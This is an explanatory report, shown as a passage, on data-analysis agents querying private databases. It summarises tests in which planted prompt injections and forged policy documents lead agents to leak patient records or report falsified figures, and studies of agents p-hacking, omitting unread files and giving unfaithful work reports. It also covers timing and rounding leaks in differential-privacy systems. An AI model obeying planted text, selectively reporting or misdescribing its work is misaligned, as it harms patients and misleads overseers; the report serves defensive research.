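| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 24% | 44% | 4% |

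The injected-code test did not apply to BigQuery, whose agent runs only SQL. Wang and colleagues attribute Databricks' resistance to strong policy instructions that apply throughout the session. That is plausible, but the tests do not separate the effect of the instructions from the effects of the platform's permissions and classifier.

Changing the model helped against forged permissions but not against injected queries. Injected queries succeeded more often against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 than against DeepSeek-V3.2, although chance could explain the gap of five or six successes in 25 tests.

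A sandbox, which isolates the code an agent runs from the rest of the computer, limited the damage but did not prevent the attacks. DB-GPT runs code in a sandbox and still had the highest success rate for injected code, at 68%. Of its 150 *hijack* tests, 11.3% affected the sandbox and none affected anything outside it. With the other three open-source agents, between 2.7% and 9.3% of tests affected the host computer, the network or files outside the agent's workspace. Some of these attacks left scheduled tasks that kept running the attacker's commands.

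A sandbox protects the computer, but code inside it can still read any table the agent is allowed to query, and can send the contents out if the sandbox has a network connection.

### The same injection in the two designs

Suppose a hospital stores patients' comments from a web form, and someone plants an instruction in one of them. A manager asks an agent what patients on the hip ward complain about.

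In the raw-table design, the agent reads the comments, including the planted one. It then looks up the 40 patients with a certain condition and sends their names and diagnoses to the attacker, if it has a way to. If the agent uses a shared account, the attacker may be able to get every patient's record, whatever the manager is allowed to see.

In the interface-only design, the agent never sees the comments, so this attack fails, but the agent also can't answer the manager's question. An attacker would have to get the planted text to the agent another way, perhaps in a spreadsheet of ward codes that a supplier sent and the manager uploaded.

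If that happens, the agent still cannot fetch a patient's record, but it can send the queries that reveal the most about one person. Suppose the manager has a quota of ε = 1, and the agent uses it on two counts that only the target patient could match. An attacker who was 50% sure of the patient's diagnosis can become at most 73% sure, and only if the agent can send the answers out. If the hospital let one agent use the hospital's whole budget of ε = 10, the attacker could become more than 99.99% sure.

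The attacker can do other harm without learning anything. The agent could use up the manager's quota or, if there are no quotas, the budget that all analysts share, and the log would show the manager's account. It could also receive an answer of 42.7 and report 12. (Planted facts can change a report in a similar way without giving the agent any orders.)

### Whose permissions the agent uses

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs, but a shared account gives it more. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for a guide to the tax tables with sample rows, and the agent opens a table of taxpayers' personal details that the user could not have opened.

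A shared account also explains why Willison and Supabase seem to disagree about the Supabase demonstration. Willison writes that the agent's account bypassed row-level security, the rules that decide which rows each user may see. Supabase writes that the database still enforced those rules. Both are right, because the rules applied to ordinary accounts but the agent's account was exempt.

If the agent connects with the user's own permissions, an attack can reach only what that user may read. This would have limited the damage at Supabase, but OMNI-LEAK succeeded despite this protection because the attacker waited for a privileged user. A hospital could go further and limit the agent to the data each task needs, since a question about departments does not require Social Security numbers.

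Progent, a defence against prompt injection, uses a language model to write rules for each task, and ordinary code then checks every action against them. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues tested it on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in simulated banking, messaging and office tasks. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to manipulate the rule-writing model succeeded 2.6% of the time.

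The protection reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to the model. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which develops agent-security tools, and they acknowledge that their single handwritten attack may have been weak. Progent checks which action the agent takes and with what details, but not where those details came from. If the task allows the agent to email a colleague, the rules may not stop it from including a patient list.

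### Closing the ways out

An outsider can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, so a curator could give the agent no way to send anything.

Defenders can easily miss a route by which data can leave. In the Agentforce attack that Infosecurity Magazine reported, the data left through lookups of web addresses. When Naik and colleagues removed the email agent, the attacker used the public table instead. Read-only access would close that route, but Supabase warns that prompt injection remains its main concern even in read-only mode. The agent still has to reply to the user, and if the reply displays an image from the web, the image's address can carry data.

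Supabase recommends that a person approve each action, but warns that users tire of approving and that some of the text may be off the screen. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes approval at every step as impractical for a database agent, because the number of requests grows with every question and query; the manager's 22 counts, for example, would have needed 22 approvals.

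Another design in the same paper keeps the database's text away from the model. The model writes the query and the analysis code, and ordinary software runs them and shows the user the result. Text in the database therefore cannot influence any model, but the results can still reveal protected information. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from seeing one result before choosing its next query, which this design prevents.

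### Labelling data and checking destinations

Information-flow control lets an agent read sensitive or untrusted data but restricts what it can do afterwards. Each piece of data has a label that records how secret it is and how far to trust its source. Anything the agent derives from several inputs gets a label from all of them:

secrecy of the result = the highest secrecy among the inputs

trust in the result = the lowest trust among the inputs

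Before the agent uses a tool, such as one that sends email or writes to a table, ordinary code compares the label with the rules for the destination. If the agent reads the planted comment, then the patient list, and tries to email the list to an outside address, the code blocks the email. It does so because the list is too secret for that address, and also because an untrusted comment influenced the decision to send it.

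*SPA* (2026) applies these rules to everything the agent does, including showing results to the user. It also covers decisions that depend on secret data. If an agent sends a blank email only when Bob has HIV, the email reveals his diagnosis, so SPA gives it the same label as the diagnosis. SPA lets a separate model without tools read untrusted text, but that model's output keeps the low-trust label, so an attacker cannot use the model to make hostile text look trustworthy.

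Applied strictly, these rules would also block ordinary statistics, because a count of patients is derived from secret records. Someone has to decide when a result may lose its label, a step called declassification. A differentially private interface is a natural place to do this. The curator could let the agent share noisy answers, because the privacy budget limits their total leakage, and block anything else derived from the raw rows.

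Labels also tend to spread too far, a problem called label creep. Once an agent has read one secret record, everything it writes afterwards may count as secret. *Sightline* (2026) describes a method that estimates which inputs actually influenced an action and drops the labels of the rest. Combined with a rule that blocked risky actions influenced by untrusted data, the method let through none of 34 attacks, though a test of that size cannot rule out a true failure rate of about 8%.

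### The FlowSeal study

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested information-flow control on personal assistants that hold private information about someone. In one scenario, an assistant knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife tries to obtain it. Their system, FlowSeal, has four main parts:

- Each protected record carries a label showing whose it is, taken from the system that stores it.
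- Instructions tell the agent which records are protected and how to ask their owner for consent.
- An interceptor, which is ordinary code, tracks which records the agent has read and checks every attempt to write or share something.
- If the destination is neither approved nor banned, a separate language model compares the protected records with the proposed message and answers only "safe" or "blocked".

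FlowSeal was compared with a defence that relies on detailed written instructions to the agent. Each attack ran three times on 105 scenarios, and the table shows the share of sensitive items that leaked.

| Attack | Written instructions | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent to fill in its part of a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Ask the agent to delete the false entries from a list | 75.6% | 2.3% |
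| Make the request by email and collect the data from a shared page | 43.8% | 2.2% |

Checking messages for sensitive words is not enough to stop the deletion attack, because the agent writes nothing secret. The attacker can infer that the entries the agent leaves in place are true.

FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% for the written instructions and 75.9% for the best of the other defences. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage from the deletion attack was 34.7% with an existing privacy checker and zero with FlowSeal. FlowSeal added about $0.017 to the cost of each run.

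Shim and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the system to see what each contributed, using the shared-page attack.

| Version | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Without the instructions to the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| Without the interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checking model always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Checking model always answers "blocked" | 1.3% | 0.0% |

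The interceptor and the checking model together provide most of the protection. Shim and colleagues prove that protected information cannot reach an unauthorised destination unless the checking model makes a mistake, so the guarantee depends on that model's accuracy. Very small leak rates may be unreliable. A system that blocks every message to an unknown recipient should leak almost nothing, so the 1.3% in the last row may include scoring errors.

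FlowSeal was also too cautious. When the owner was willing to consent to a legitimate request, FlowSeal shared only 32.7% of the information it should have, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the other defences. In a hospital, a doctor could fail to receive a record that the patient had agreed to share.

Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their study, leaving it to other tools and to better models. They cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer prompt-injection failures than a model from four months earlier. FlowSeal's interceptor checks every outgoing action, whatever the cause, so it should still catch an agent that tries to email a patient list because of planted text. But the checking model reads the proposed message, so an attacker might get the agent to include text that misleads the checker too.

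Better models alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because an outsider who can submit a web form can usually submit it a hundred times. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, in which attacks on coding agents succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

### Where the labels fail

CaMeL, which Supabase recommends, also enforces its rules outside the model. One model plans the work and a separate one reads untrusted text. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of the tasks in a standard benchmark under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. Its designers showed that it can still leak information indirectly, for example through whether an error occurs, much as a refusal can reveal a patient's diagnosis.

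Most such results come from fixed sets of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues warn that twelve earlier defences, which tried to make the model itself resist or detect hostile text, also looked strong on tests of that kind. When researchers designed attacks for each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Rules in ordinary code are probably harder to defeat, but the small Progent test is weak evidence for that.

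The labels also have to be correct when they are first assigned. If the manager uploads the supplier's spreadsheet, the system may treat its text as the manager's own words and trust it fully. One system, FIDES, treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

Some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text. If a patient writes to move an appointment, the agent has to change the calendar on a stranger's request. Designers usually have the agent ask the user to approve the change, which brings back the problem of users tiring of approval requests. Labels do not stop a misleading summary, because it goes only to the manager, who is allowed to read it.

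## Wrong answers from the agent

A hospital manager who believes a misleading summary may send extra nurses to the wrong ward, even though the summary discloses no private data. An agent can produce a wrong answer in four ways, only one of which, planted evidence, requires an attacker.

| Cause | Example | Needs an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted false evidence | An uploaded file tells the agent to multiply every figure by 1.5 | Yes |
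| A query that does not match the question | The agent counts last year's patients instead of last quarter's | No |
| Noise read as signal | The agent names the worst ward when that ward's count was high by chance | No |
| Selective or invented reporting | The agent looks at 22 counts and mentions only the alarming one, or supplies a figure it never obtained | No |

An agent is more likely to report selectively when its user wants a particular result. It can also receive false evidence through an honest mistake, for example when a supplier sends an outdated list of ward codes.

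### Planted false evidence

Planted evidence misleads the agent with false facts, whereas a prompt injection gives it instructions. Wang and colleagues tested four ways of planting evidence, which differ in where the attacker puts the false information.

| Where the attacker plants the falsehood | Databricks | BigQuery | Four open-source agents (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A column comment or notes field | 24% | 8% | 0–40% |
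| A file that the agent converts into data other analysts use | 44% | Not tested | 8–76% |
| A document that contradicts the database | 80% | 84% | 0–100% |
| A forged policy document that looks newer or fuller than the real one | 80% | 88% | 8–68% |

The last two techniques exploit the lack of a rule for choosing between conflicting sources. The attacker plants the falsehood in the kind of source the agent tends to trust more. False column comments were less effective, mainly because agents often didn't read them.

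The success rates measure how often the agent's answer fell within 10% of the attacker's target, not how often the agent was wrong. If the true revenue is £1 million and the planted file inflates it to £1.5 million, any answer from £1.35 million to £1.65 million counts as a success, while £1.2 million counts as a failure, although it is 20% too high. The agents that fell for the attacks mostly adopted the false figure outright. When Wang and colleagues tightened the limit from 10% to 1%, the contradicting document still worked on DeepAnalyze every time, and its success rate on DB-GPT fell only from 52% to 44%.

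With 25 tests per technique, an observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate of about 60% to 93%. The researchers gave BigQuery the false documents as plain text, so the BigQuery results show how the agent weighs evidence it has already read, but not how often it would come across such evidence.

Databricks' agent had resisted nearly every *hijack* attack, yet the forged policy worked on it more often than on any open-source agent. An agent that follows written policy carefully may be easier to fool this way, because a forged policy gives it a rule to follow, whereas a hijack requires it to break one. A better model helped mainly against the contradicting document. On DB-GPT, that document worked 52% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 8–12% with the three other models. The forged policy worked 36% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 28–44% with the others.

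Some attacks worked against all four models, including false rules that told the agent to cap values at a threshold, which looks like a legitimate statistical choice. Such a cap would look even more ordinary on a private interface, where the curator already caps each person's contribution.

Access control does not help because no one breaks an access rule. The attacker writes where outsiders may write, the agent reads a document it may read, and the manager receives a total that managers may see. Differential privacy does not help either, because its guarantee still holds when later processing makes the answer wrong. For example, the interface can return a sound answer of 42.7, and the agent can multiply it by 1.5 and report 64.

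### Queries that do not match the question

Agents often get data questions wrong even without an attacker, as Ma and colleagues found. They also depart from written methods. In *Large Language Model-Based Agents for Automated Research Reproducibility* (2025), agents based on GPT-4o, now an old model, tried to reproduce published studies of Alzheimer's disease, and their statistical methods differed somewhat from the originals in every attempt. The paper suggests that missing detail in the instructions may explain this better than a lack of ability.

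On a private interface, noise makes such mistakes harder to notice. Suppose 40 patients were readmitted last quarter, but the agent uses the wrong dates and selects a group of 44. On an ordinary database, a colleague who remembers 40 would question an answer of 44. On the private interface at ε = 0.5, the answer might be 42.7, which is a normal result for either group. Even if someone spots the mistake, the corrected query uses another 0.5 of the privacy budget.

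### Noise read as signal

Suppose an agent counts readmissions on two wards at ε = 0.5 and receives 12 and 15. The noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 4. If the true counts were equal, noise would produce a gap of 3 or more about 39% of the time, and a gap larger than about 8 only 5% of the time. If the second ward really had three more readmissions, the answers would still put the wards in the wrong order about 20% of the time.

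Even exact counts of 12 and 15 would be weak evidence that one ward is worse, because readmissions vary by chance. If patients return independently, the difference between two counts of this size has a standard deviation of about 5, which the interface's noise raises to about 6.6.

Comparing many groups makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent ranks 50 clinics that each had exactly 12 readmissions. The largest of 50 noise values averages about 7.6, and the smallest about −7.6. The top clinic would therefore show about 20 readmissions and the bottom one about 4. The agent could then give a convincing account of a fivefold difference that came entirely from the noise.

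A second query about the top clinic, with fresh noise, would return 12 on average and show that the 20 was due to chance. However, an interface that stores its answers to prevent averaging attacks would return the same 20. The curator would need to allow a fresh answer and count it against the privacy budget.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real change as noise. *DataSage* (2025), which presents a competing system, describes a data agent that saw a sharp fall in sales in northern China in early February and put it down to random variation. The Lunar New Year holiday often falls around then and is a more likely cause. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that an agent told to distrust small differences could miss real ones.

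Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often agents mistake privacy noise for a finding. The closest evidence concerns chance variation in a sample of people.

### Searching until something looks significant

Analysts usually use a p-value to judge whether a result could be due to chance. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. By convention, a result with a p-value of 0.05 or less counts as significant. If there is no real effect and the analyst chooses the analysis before seeing the data, the result will be significant 5% of the time.

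Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested whether coding agents keep to that rate. They simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants, half of them randomly assigned to the programme. Each dataset recorded nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, at six and twelve months. The programme had no effect on any of them. They told the agent that a team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study, and let it choose the outcome and the details of the analysis.

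| Model | Share of datasets with a significant result |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

An agent that tested all 18 outcome measures once and reported the best would find something significant about 60% of the time, if the measures were independent. Reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests, so GPT-6-Luna was probably also trying subgroups and different versions of the analysis. It also reported significant results 97% of the time on real data from three economics studies in which the researchers had made sure the treatment had no effect.

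*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes p-hacking, the human version of this behaviour, as trying reasonable analyses until one is significant and reporting only that one. An agent can do this without intending to mislead. In a study of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna tried six outcomes and chose the one with the clearest estimate. In its log, it called this search a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". When Gunsilius and colleagues reran the agent on parts of the data, it chose that analysis in 79 of 500 runs where the result looked strong, and in 32 of 500 where it did not.

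The wording of the request matters, since "compelling" invites a search. The same model can behave differently on another task. When asked for the most statistically compelling finding about minimum wages, Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the smallest p-value and explained that it had looked at about 30 results. A manager who asks an agent what stands out in the readmission figures comes closer to inviting a search, and the noise added by a private interface gives the agent more chance findings to pick from.

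### Reports that do not match the work

An agent may also misdescribe what it did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents wrote for software developers and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review a set of files and left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files.

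These studies cover software and document review, not database queries. But agents using a private interface regularly face the same situation, because they can run out of budget before they finish. If the hospital cuts off the manager's agent after five of its 22 counts, the agent should report that the other 17 are missing. Nobody appears to have tested whether agents do this.

Some reports contain figures with no source. One failure of data-analysis assistants listed in *ConDABench* (2025) is reporting trends and numbers that are not in the data. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites MLR-Bench, a benchmark of AI research agents, in which about 80% of the cases inspected had fabricated or invalid experimental results. Writing a research paper is much harder for an agent than counting patients, so that rate probably overstates the risk for simple queries.

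### How adaptive questions overfit a dataset

An agent that chooses each query based on earlier answers can reach a false conclusion even if every answer is exact and it reports them all. It may overfit, meaning that its conclusion holds for the people in the dataset but not for others.

Suppose a hospital has 400 patients, half of whom were readmitted, and 100 yes-or-no facts about each patient that have nothing to do with readmission, such as whether their phone number is even. The agent does the following:

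1. It queries how many patients each fact predicts correctly. A useless fact should be right for 200 patients, but by chance it is typically right for about 8 more or 8 fewer.
2. It reverses every fact that was right for fewer than 200 patients. The facts now look right 52% of the time on average.
3. It lets all 100 facts vote on each patient and queries how often the vote is right.

The answer to the last query is about 65%, although the vote would be right only 50% of the time for new patients. If someone had fixed the voting rule in advance, luck would produce a score this high about once in a billion attempts. The agent reached this score in 101 queries because it built and tested the rule on the same patients.

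Differential privacy limits this because the agent's rule cannot depend much on any one patient. If the patients are independent of one another, a rule built without one patient's record would be right about that patient half the time, because the agent would have learned nothing about them. Including the record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so the rule's accuracy on patients in the dataset averages at most e^ε × 50%. With a total epsilon of 0.1, this limit is about 55%.

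The effect in practice can be much stronger than this bound. The table shows the example again with Laplace noise in the 100 counts.

| Epsilon per count | Total for 100 counts | Standard deviation of the noise | Vote's accuracy on the same 400 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 0 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 14 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 141 | 52% |

At a total of 1, the bound is above 100% and therefore uninformative, but the overfitting has nearly gone. However, noise of 141 in counts of about 200 would also hide any fact that really did predict readmission. A dataset of 400 patients is too small to answer 100 questions about each of them both privately and usefully.

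Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) turned this connection into a practical method in *The reusable holdout*. The analyst explores one part of the data freely, while an interface controls access to the rest, the holdout. When the analyst submits a finding, the interface checks it against both parts. If the two results roughly agree, the interface returns the figure from the part the analyst already has. If they disagree, it returns a noisy figure from the holdout and deducts from a budget. The budget lasts much longer because only findings that overfit use it up.

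The method protects the validity of the findings, but it gives the patients in the first part of the data no privacy from the analyst. A hospital could instead let an agent explore made-up or public records, if these resemble its own patients' records closely enough. Once the budget is used up, further analysis needs new data. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues similarly that, without new measurements, further work by data-analysis agents usually adds plausible explanations instead of deciding between them.

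### Error margins with each answer

The curator can return a margin of error with every answer, such as 15 ± 6. The margin uses no extra epsilon, because the scale of the noise does not depend on the records.

The interface should calculate the margin for the whole comparison, because the right margin depends on the claim. At ε = 0.5, a margin of 6 suits a single count, but a comparison of two counts needs about 8. For all 50 clinics to fall within their margins at once with 95% probability, each margin has to be about 14. An agent that receives 50 separate margins of 6 will usually find a few clinics outside them by chance.

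A margin of error for privacy noise does not cover chance variation among patients or the error from capping large contributions. It does not reveal a planted rule or a query about the wrong group, since a precise answer to the wrong question has a small margin too. The agent may also omit the margin from its report or choose the result that looks best despite it. The agents that Gunsilius and colleagues tested calculated p-values, which serve much the same purpose, and still reported chance results as findings.

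### Recorded sources and a stated order of trust

Wang and colleagues recommend that agents track where each piece of evidence came from and how much authority it has. A curator could state, for example, that the official column definitions outrank any uploaded file. If an uploaded file contained an instruction to multiply revenue by 1.5, the agent would then use revenue as stored and mention the conflict.

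The ranking has to depend on who stored a document and where, because a forged policy can claim to be newer and more official than the real one. A document's rank also has to carry over when the agent converts the document into another form. In the second technique in the table of planted evidence, the attacker has the agent turn a false file into shared data, which then looks as trustworthy as the data around it. Information-flow labels can solve this by giving the converted data the trust level of the original file. Wang and colleagues did not test how much these measures reduce the success rates.

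A record of sources cannot reveal a falsehood in the highest-ranked source, such as an official definition that is out of date or that a dishonest employee has changed. It also doesn't protect against noise or an agent that uses honest sources selectively.

### Running the work again outside the agent

Ordinary software can check a report by running the agent's queries again and comparing the results with the figures in the text. On a private interface, it should compare the report with the stored answers instead. A new answer would use more epsilon and have different noise, so the check would have to ignore differences of up to about 8. Comparing the report with the stored answer of 42.7 detects any altered figure and uses no more epsilon.

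This catches invented and miscopied numbers, but not errors in the query itself. If the agent has written the false rule into its query, the second run will also multiply by 1.5. The stored answers show that the agent made 22 counts and reported one, but not whether the other 21 mattered. A separate model can help by checking the report against the record of the work. The detector in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* scored 93% on a measure that balances missed problems against false alarms, about 13 points above the comparison method.

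To detect selection, Gunsilius and colleagues run the agent again as well as its code:

1. They save the agent's analysis code and its p-value, p.
2. They run the code on many random parts of the data, typically a tenth of the participants.
3. They separate the parts where the p-value is at most p from the parts where it is higher.
4. They give a fresh copy of the agent parts of both kinds, with the original request, and count how often it chooses the same analysis.

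If a₁ is the share of runs that choose the analysis where it looks strong, and a₀ the share where it does not, then

corrected p = p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6-Luna reported p = 0.025. It chose the same analysis in 12.6% of the runs where the result looked strong and 7.2% of the others, which gives a corrected p-value of 0.043. Because the number of runs was limited, the corrected value could be as high as 0.052, so the result is no longer clearly significant at the 0.05 level.

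On simulated trials with no effect, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false findings from 98% to 5.1%, using 640 extra runs per analysis. But when the researchers added a real effect, the corrected test found it 49% of the time, using 240 runs per analysis, while a test chosen in advance would have found it 79% of the time.

The method assumes that the agent accurately describes its analysis, and the 37% rate of unfaithful reports from coding agents suggests that this is a weak point. Gunsilius and colleagues reduced the risk in one application by having a stronger model compare the analyses. In its present form, the method also uses too much privacy budget for a private interface. If each run used ε = 0.5, 640 runs would use a total ε of 320. The curator could run everything on its own side, but the corrected p-value would still depend on the records and would need noise.

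Preregistration, which means choosing the analysis in advance, avoids the need for the correction but removes much of the agent's freedom to explore. Someone can also have an agent try every analysis in secret and then preregister the best one. A private interface makes this harder because the curator has a record of every query.

### Proving that the noise is real

The false answer may come from the curator. Suppose a hospital wants to appear to have fewer readmissions, so it publishes 37 when the count is 40, without adding any random noise. Noise drawn honestly at ε = 0.5 would be −3 or lower about 11% of the time, so nobody could tell that the hospital had lied. A hospital could prove it was honest by revealing the noise, but that would also reveal the exact count.

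Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, found a way to prove that the noise is genuine without revealing it. Their noise is the number of heads in a long series of coin tosses, less the expected number. The method relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A commitment hides a number, prevents its author from changing it later, and can be added to other commitments without anyone opening them. For a hospital count, the protocol works as follows:

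1. Someone publishes a commitment to each patient's value, 0 or 1.
2. The curator chooses a secret coin (0 or 1) for each toss, publishes a commitment to it, and proves that it is 0 or 1 without showing which.
3. The curator and the analyst's software together generate a public coin for each toss. Each side commits to a random number before seeing the other's, so neither can control the result.
4. Where the public coin is 1, the curator flips its secret coin. The result is random even if the curator chose its coins dishonestly, and the analyst cannot see it.
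5. The curator publishes the count plus the total of the final coins. The software adds up the commitments and checks that they match.

Biswas and Cormode timed the protocol on a laptop-class processor with a million records and 262,144 coins. The steps took about 19 seconds in total, excluding network delays, most of it spent proving and checking that each secret coin was 0 or 1.

The protocol's larger drawback is inaccuracy. The paper's formula requires about 5,800 coins for ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.000001, and their total has a standard deviation of 38, compared with 2.8 for Laplace noise. The formula is probably cautious, and a tighter analysis might allow fewer coins. With 5,800 coins, the protocol would be accurate enough for a count of 4,000 but not for a ward's count of 12 readmissions.

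The protocol handles counts, and *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (2025) extends the idea to medians. Its security depends on some mathematical problems being too hard for any real computer to solve. Biswas and Cormode prove that no such protocol can guard against both a curator and an analyst with unlimited computing power.

The proof cannot detect false records that were there from the start. In the original design, people commit to their own values, so the curator cannot leave someone out. Hospital patients do not do this, so the hospital would have to commit to its own records, and it could omit three readmissions before doing so. The proof also covers only the answer that leaves the interface, not whether the agent sent the right query, allowed for the noise or copied the answer correctly into its report.

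## Auditing the guarantee, the code and the session logs

A curator who promises ε = 0.5 may have made a mistake in the code. In an empirical privacy audit, testers attack their own system to check whether its real privacy loss stays within the claimed epsilon. An agent that never breaks a rule may still be collecting answers for an attacker, so a log review examines what the agent asked, received and did. Both checks differ from query auditing, which means deciding whether to answer a query.

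### Where a correct proof meets a real computer

Proofs of differential privacy describe an ideal procedure that calculates with infinitely precise numbers and gives the analyst only the answer. Real interfaces fall short of this ideal in ways that *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) lists as "privacy hazards". That document was the draft of the NIST guidelines that Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) completed. The table lists the hazards from the draft that matter most for a query interface.

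| Hazard | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Rounding in computer arithmetic | The noise vanishes beside a very large number, or its digits give away the true answer |
| Running time | A query takes longer if a particular person is in the data |
| Errors in the underlying database | A query divides by zero only if the target is present, so the error message reveals it |
| Open-ended querying | The curator has to guess how many queries will come, and has to keep the original records within reach of the system |
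| Wrong assumptions about trust | The curator, or someone who breaks into its server, releases the records directly |
| Poor security or access control | Someone copies the original records, and the guarantee no longer means anything |
| Free text, images and video | Nobody can say whose data a passage is, so the guarantee has no clear unit |
| Collecting too much | The curator takes on risk for records it never needed |

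Near and Darais consider timing and error messages a less serious risk where analysts cannot write their own queries or see how long replies take, but a data agent usually does both.

### Running time that depends on the data

Haeberlen and colleagues attacked PINQ's running time as well as its privacy budget. In their example, a query always returns 0, but takes an hour if John Doe has watched adult films and less than a second if he has not. The system approves the query because its answer contains no information about anyone, but the attacker learns whether he has watched them from how long the query takes.

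A time limit on each step does not stop a program from leaking information through its running time. PINQ runs the analyst's program on one record at a time. An attacker can make every step last two milliseconds except the one that finds John Doe, which stops at once. A step can also fill the computer's memory, which slows down the steps after it.

The steps can communicate in other ways too. Suppose the program sets a marker when it finds John Doe's record, and that step and every later one return 1. If his is record 3,000 of 10,000, the total is 7,001, whereas it would be 0 if he had no record. Noise meant to hide a change of 1 cannot hide that difference. Airavat blocked such markers by stopping the whole query and reporting that it was not differentially private, which told the attacker that the record existed.

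The Fuzz system closes these routes by giving every step the same fixed time. Fuzz waits if a step finishes early, and if a step runs late, Fuzz stops it and uses a default value the analyst chose before the query ran. At two milliseconds each, 10,000 records take 20 seconds whether or not John Doe is among them. Because the default value lies within the range of ordinary results, one person still cannot change the total by more than the sensitivity allows. An honest analyst can avoid default values by testing the query on made-up data and allowing a little extra time per step.

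The fixed-time repair makes queries slower and the database's size public. Adding a random delay instead gives a weaker guarantee, because a delay can lengthen a query but never shorten it. Other researchers later found that even with the fixed-time repair, a step could leak information through timing by returning unusual numbers that slowed down Fuzz's own arithmetic.

A curator whose interface accepts only simple counts could hold every reply until a fixed time, set by the size of the table. Queries that ran past that time would need an answer that does not depend on the data, as late steps do in Fuzz.

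### Rounding that gives away the answer

Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, found a leak in the noisy answer itself. In his simple example, the noise is always an even number and the attacker knows that a count is either 39 or 40. The answer is then even only if the count is 40, so the attacker learns the count however large the noise is.

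Ordinary Laplace noise has a subtler version of this flaw. Programs usually generate it by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, taking the logarithm and multiplying by the scale λ. Computers round such numbers to about 16 significant digits, so some results come up too often and others never appear. Adding the true count shifts these gaps, so the possible answers for a count of 0 differ from those for a count of 1.

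Mironov gives an example with λ = 3. Just above 1.5, the computer can store numbers only in steps of about 0.0000000000000002. An answer two steps above 1.5 can come only from a true count of 1, and an answer three steps above can come only from a count of 0. A single such answer reveals which dataset is behind the interface, which no finite epsilon allows.

PINQ, Airavat, Fuzz and GUPT all generated noise this way, although Airavat's code left the noise routine unfinished and Mironov completed it with a standard library. Some of these systems were designed specifically to prevent timing leaks. An analyst reading a chart would see 42.7 without the final digits, but an agent that receives the interface's reply as data may get all of them.

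Mironov considered two flawed repairs, then proved that a third, the snapping mechanism, works. It limits the answer to a fixed range and rounds it to a coarse grid after adding the noise, which removes the revealing digits. For a count at ε = 0.5, the grid has steps of 2, so 42.7 becomes 42. The open-source library diffprivlib includes the mechanism. Near and Darais write that most libraries meant for practical use now deal with rounding in some way, and they advise curators to use these instead of writing their own.

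Another repair is to draw noise only in whole numbers. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* proposes this for Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, because no computer can exactly represent a sample from a continuous curve. But *Are We There Yet?* (2021) found that the time taken to draw whole-number noise can reveal its size. If the timing shows that the noise was 3 in either direction and the answer is 43, the true count is 40 or 46. An attacker who already knew it was 39 or 40 now knows it is 40. This repair for rounding reopens the timing problem, so a curator has to fix both in the same piece of code.

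The random number generator can also be a weakness, because an attacker who can predict the noise can subtract it. Mironov points out that many standard generators are too predictable for security use.

### Sums that one person can change too much

The noise can also be too small for the query, as it was when the hospital described earlier forgot that one patient could make 12 visits. Software can introduce a similar error. In *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries and How to Fix It*, Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022) concluded that essentially all differential privacy libraries added too little noise to some sums, because computers do not add numbers the way the proofs assume.

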